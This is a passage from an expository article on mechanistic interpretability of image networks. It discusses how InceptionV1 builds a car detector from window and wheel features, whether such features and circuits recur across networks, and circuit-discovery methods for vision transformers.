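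Gorton covered InceptionV1's first five convolutional layers, ending with 3b, and used two to eight times as many features as units. Several polysemantic units split into purer features. For example, unit 376 of 3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton selected these examples and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that features are purer than units.

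Whether a network appears to have a particular feature can depend partly on the autoencoder's settings, which the researcher chooses. For example, unit 359 of 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on activity. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger.

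Gorton's autoencoder for 3b also covered only the units in that layer's 5×5 branch. Later training on the whole layer showed that many features span several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its pattern in the 5×5 branch. A search for the car signal in 4d should therefore include all 528 units.

Bozoukov trained on whole layers, from 4a to 4e, which includes the layers before and after the car signal appears to disperse. He used 16 times as many features as units, which would be 8,448 for 4d, and allowed exactly 32 to be active at a time. This fixed number replaces the penalty on activity and, together with other changes, reduces the number of features that never activate. The features he describes are mostly for animals and their parts, and none are for cars. He chose these examples to show how the branches specialize, so a car feature could easily exist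 without appearing in the paper. He used the same settings throughout and didn't test whether different settings produce the same features.

He also traced features from one layer to the next, with a method that would also suit the car signal. He removed the activations in which a feature was strongest, found the position in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature there whose pattern best matched the activations. From features in layer 4b for animals facing left and right, he traced a path to an animal-face feature in 4c, and then to features in 4d for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

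If the 2020 account is right, applying the same procedure to a car feature in 4c should lead to a feature in 4d that responds to cars and whose pattern lies largely on dog units. If the pattern lay mostly on the car units that Rajaram and colleagues found, the car signal would be much less mixed than that account suggests. Given Gorton's experience with the double curves, neither result would be convincing unless the same pattern appeared with several settings and random starting points.

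## Whether other networks build objects from parts in the same way

The circuit with windows above wheels belongs to one trained network. Another network could resemble InceptionV1 in three ways:

- Shared units: it also has detectors for windows, wheels and cars.
- Shared connections: its window and wheel detectors feed its car detector, with windows exciting it at the top and wheels at the bottom.
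- Shared steps: it gets from a photograph to a label such as "minivan" by way of that car detector.

### Same units, different connections

Two networks can have the same detectors but connect them differently. Suppose networks A and B both have detectors for windows, wheels, shiny metal and cars. A's car detector adds the outputs of its window and wheel detectors and subtracts 1, while B's takes input only from its shiny metal detector.

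| Photograph | Windows | Wheels | Shiny metal | Car detector in A | Car detector in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House front | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wooden cart | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the first four photographs, every unit in A has the same activation as its counterpart in B, although the two car detectors have no inputs in common. The activations differ only on the photograph of the kettle. If one photograph in ten shows a car and one in a thousand shows a kettle, the two car detectors still have a correlation of 0.99.

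Matching connections don't guarantee that two networks combine parts in the same way either. The toy car detector from earlier was AND-like or OR-like depending on its bias, even with the same kernels. Two networks could also use identical car circuits differently, for example if one relies on the car detector to label minivans and the other relies mostly on paint and glass.

Conversely, a network could follow the same steps without having matching units. When Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them, most single-unit detectors disappeared, although the mixtures held the same information. So a network with no wheel unit may still have a wheel signal spread over several units.

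### The evidence from 2020

In the essay that described the car circuit, Olah and colleagues also made a general claim, which they call universality and present as speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They start from the widely accepted fact that image networks learn similar detectors for edges and stripes in their first layer. They argue that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would be natural for those features to recur across networks and connect in the same ways.

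The evidence from Olah and colleagues consists of two kinds of unit, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they show in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers also report finding a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

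"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its evidence that different networks learn the same low-level features "anecdotal", and leaves open whether these features are the exception or the rule. Curve detectors are among the units most likely to recur, because curves help in recognizing almost anything. Wheel detectors are useful only if the training images contain wheels and the labels depend on them.

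The 2020 essay describes the car circuit only in InceptionV1. Wheel detection seems fairly common, since other researchers have found it in AlexNet, in ResNet-50 and, using Visual Concept Connectome, in VGG-16. None of these findings includes a car detector with windows at the top of its kernel and wheels at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues also describe what better evidence would require. Researchers would first have to show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. A fur texture detector and a dog body detector, for example, could be highly correlated but still differ in important ways. Researchers would then have to find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

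For cars, the easiest test would be to retrain InceptionV1 from several random starting points, label the units in 4b and 4c without looking at the weights between them, and then plot the kernels from window and wheel units into any car detector. If most of the new networks had windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, the layout would not be an accident of one training run. The same experiment might help separate real connections from interference among the thousands of small weights into 4c:447, because in the toy networks of Olah, Turner and Conerly, real connections recurred across training runs and interference weights did not.

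### Matching units by their activity

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) tests for shared units much more systematically. It covers eight networks. Three generate images, and the other five analyse them: three versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, trained in different ways. To compare two networks, the method has a generator produce 1,600 images and runs them through one of the analysing networks. It then enlarges the units' maps to a common size and calculates the correlation between every unit $a$ of one network and every unit $b$ of the other, over all images $i$ and positions $x$:

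$$r=\frac{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)(b_{i,x}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i,x}(b_{i,x}-\bar b)^2}}$$

Two units match if each is among the other's five best partners. Units from several networks form a group if they all match the same unit of the generator, and similar groups are merged into one concept. This typically gives around 50 concepts for a set of images. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the concepts include the fish, a person's head and hands, a shirt, skin tone and contours.

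This is good evidence for shared units, because the networks differ in architecture, task and training. But the formula compares only activations, not the weights that connect units, so it would match networks A and B perfectly on the first four photographs in the table.

A match between networks doesn't confirm a unit's label. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a supposed tongue unit in a generator and the matching unit in a ResNet-50 were both active where the tongue would normally be. *Rosetta Neurons* acknowledges this risk of spurious correlations. Searching for generated images that reproduce a unit's activity provides a partial check. For one unit, these images showed that it responded to the colour red and not to hats.

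Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended this to much larger networks. Their vision models have between 80 million and 5 billion parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 600,000 units. They accepted a pair only if each unit was the other's single best match. The number of shared units $R$ grew with the total number of units $N$ as

$$R=c\,N^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

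where $c$ is a constant. A network with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls by a half to two thirds. Untrained networks had hardly any matches, so the growth isn't just a result of having more units to choose from.

The shared units also became purer. Dravid and colleagues showed a language model that can process images the 20 strongest examples for each unit and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. In larger networks, the answer was yes for more of the shared units and fewer of the others. (This doesn't contradict the finding that people could predict units in newer networks no better than those in InceptionV1, because that experiment drew its units at random.)

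One proposed explanation for both trends is that features compete for units. In a mathematical model of this competition, the most important features get units that respond to almost nothing else, and these units look alike in any network trained on similar data. Less important features share units, and each network mixes them differently. If this applies to InceptionV1, units like the car detector in 4c should recur in other networks, but units like the dog detectors in 4d that also respond to cars should not.

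However, Dravid and colleagues warn that shared units don't account for all shared computation. Some of it may be in circuits, or in patterns over several units, that matching single units can't detect.

### Connections in a vision transformer

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which have no kernels like those between 4b and 4c. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information between patches, using several parallel components called heads, and the image itself determines how much information moves from one patch to another. A small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately. Both parts add their results to the patch's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so the list is a running sum, known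 as the residual stream:

$$r^{(\ell+1)}=r^{(\ell)}+\sum_h a_h^{(\ell)}+m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the sum before layer $\ell$, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is what attention head $h$ adds, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP adds. A wheel signal from layer 3 is still available in layer 9 unless something cancels it, so a connection can skip layers. The path from the wheel's patch to another patch also depends on the image, so there is no fixed grid of weights in which wheels at the bottom count toward a car.

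Researchers therefore have to choose what to connect. They can look for features in the running sum and estimate how those in one layer affect those in the next, or they can treat heads and MLPs as the nodes and determine which ones depend on each other's output. Two recent studies took these approaches.

### Features in the running sum

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which it calls ViT. The study trained sparse autoencoders, which others had already applied to InceptionV1, on the running sum at every layer, and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

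The residual replacement model describes the network as a graph of these features. The strength of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later one $d$ is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the output class compared with the average class, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the data set. This estimates how much $u$ raises the class score by way of $d$. The search keeps the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features with the strongest links to them in the layer before, and so on down. To find out what drives a hidden feature, one can use its activation as $m$ in place of the class score.

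The study tested these circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table compares them with circuits of randomly chosen features. The values are averages over circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so they don't describe the circuits in the study's diagrams, which have only a few features per layer.

| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score preserved by the circuit alone | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
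| The same for random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Fall in later circuit features after removing earlier ones | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| The same for random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The last two rows are more relevant to the question of parts because they measure how features affect one another. The difference from random features is clear there, but much smaller than for the class score. The study also tested its own version of Cross-Layer Attribution, the method that recovered the car circuit. It preserved much less of the class score (56.3% in ViT) but did slightly better on effects between features (57.2%).

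In ViT, colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves combine into a more complex curve detector. DINOv2 and CLIP also combine lines at different angles into curves. These circuits resemble the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which is some evidence that very different architectures learn the same connections. But the evidence consists of a few example circuits that people judged to be similar. A stricter comparison would check whether, at every angle, lines along the curve excite the detector and lines across it inhibit it, as one would expect from the weights in InceptionV1.

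Position features also combine with others. In CLIP, a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects feed into a feature for the background at the bottom. In ViT, features for particular positions help activate one that responds to the left side of an object. The ViT feature is more relevant to cars, because "windows above wheels" describes where the parts are relative to each other, not where they are in the photograph.

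### Objects made of named parts

The same study has an example that closely resembles the car circuit. In the diagram for one photograph of a freight car, features for wheels, a container and graffiti in the second-to-last layer feed a "freight car" feature in the last layer. Other diagrams show a teapot recognized from its handle and body, and a goose from its neck, cheek, body and beak.

So at least one other kind of network seems to build objects from parts that people can name. But unlike 4c:447, the freight-car feature comes right before the label and corresponds to an output class. The cat's-face feature in ViT's circuit for a tabby is a better counterpart because, like 4c:447, it doesn't correspond to an ImageNet label. It gets input from features for whiskers and a cat's eye.

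None of these examples shows how the parts are arranged. The residual replacement model averages each feature over all patches, so wheels above a container would look the same as wheels below it. It also bypasses attention, which moves information between patches, so it doesn't explain how the network combines the parts. Most of the diagrams describe a single photograph, and their links are estimates based on gradients.

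Graffiti appears on many freight cars in ImageNet but isn't part of a freight car. The study removed a misleading feature of this kind for each of seven classes, then checked how well the network could distinguish photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading cue. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy hardly changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after). This confirms that the graffiti feature and others like it influenced the network's labels, but it doesn't test the link from wheels to the freight-car feature.

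### Circuits made of edges

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. Their method, Vi-CD, looks for the connections, or edges, that a transformer needs to recognize one class. Each component adds its output to a running sum, and an edge carries that output into the input of a later component. All heads in a layer share one input node to keep the number of edges manageable.

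For each photograph, the method uses a second version in which the object has been cut out and the gap filled with plausible background. Edges in the circuit carry activations from the original, and all other edges carry activations from the altered version. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, component $v$ receives

$$\text{input}_v=\sum_u\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\Big)$$

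where $r_u$ is the contribution of component $u$, $x$ is the original photograph and $\tilde x$ is the altered one. Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if this barely changes the score for the class. Because both versions have the same background, edges that carry only background information tend to drop out. A feature like the asphalt under a car would be less likely to get into such a circuit.

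In ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD found circuits that had almost perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the model's edges. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 edges of the types Żukowska and colleagues allow, so 10% would be about 200. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

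The accuracy was measured only on photographs of the target class, so it doesn't show that a circuit can tell that class from others. Żukowska and colleagues partly addressed this by combining the circuits for two classes, and found that the combined circuit could tell the two apart without further training.

They also tested whether they could use circuits to change a model's behaviour. When they added large misleading words to photographs, OpenCLIP chose the written word as its label 39.1% of the time. They found the circuits that carry this effect and suppressed the text signal along their edges, which reduced the figure to 2.8%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random edges worked much less well, so the discovered edges seem to carry the signal.

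None of this shows a model assembling an object from named parts. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, each of which can carry many features at once, and the edges between them have no labels such as "wheel". A zebra circuit shows which components the model needs to recognize zebras, but not whether they combine stripes, legs and a head. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of individual units to learn what each edge carries.

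Their repeated runs also show how hard it would be to compare circuits between networks. Circuits for the same class in the same network, found from different samples of 128 photographs, had an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges share 150. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this mainly to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job, though they note that small random differences in the search can also grow into larger ones. A comparison between two networks would first have to match their components, since head 3 of one network has no natural counterpart in another. Even then, circuits from two networks with an overlap of 0.6 could be as similar as circuits from two runs on a single network.
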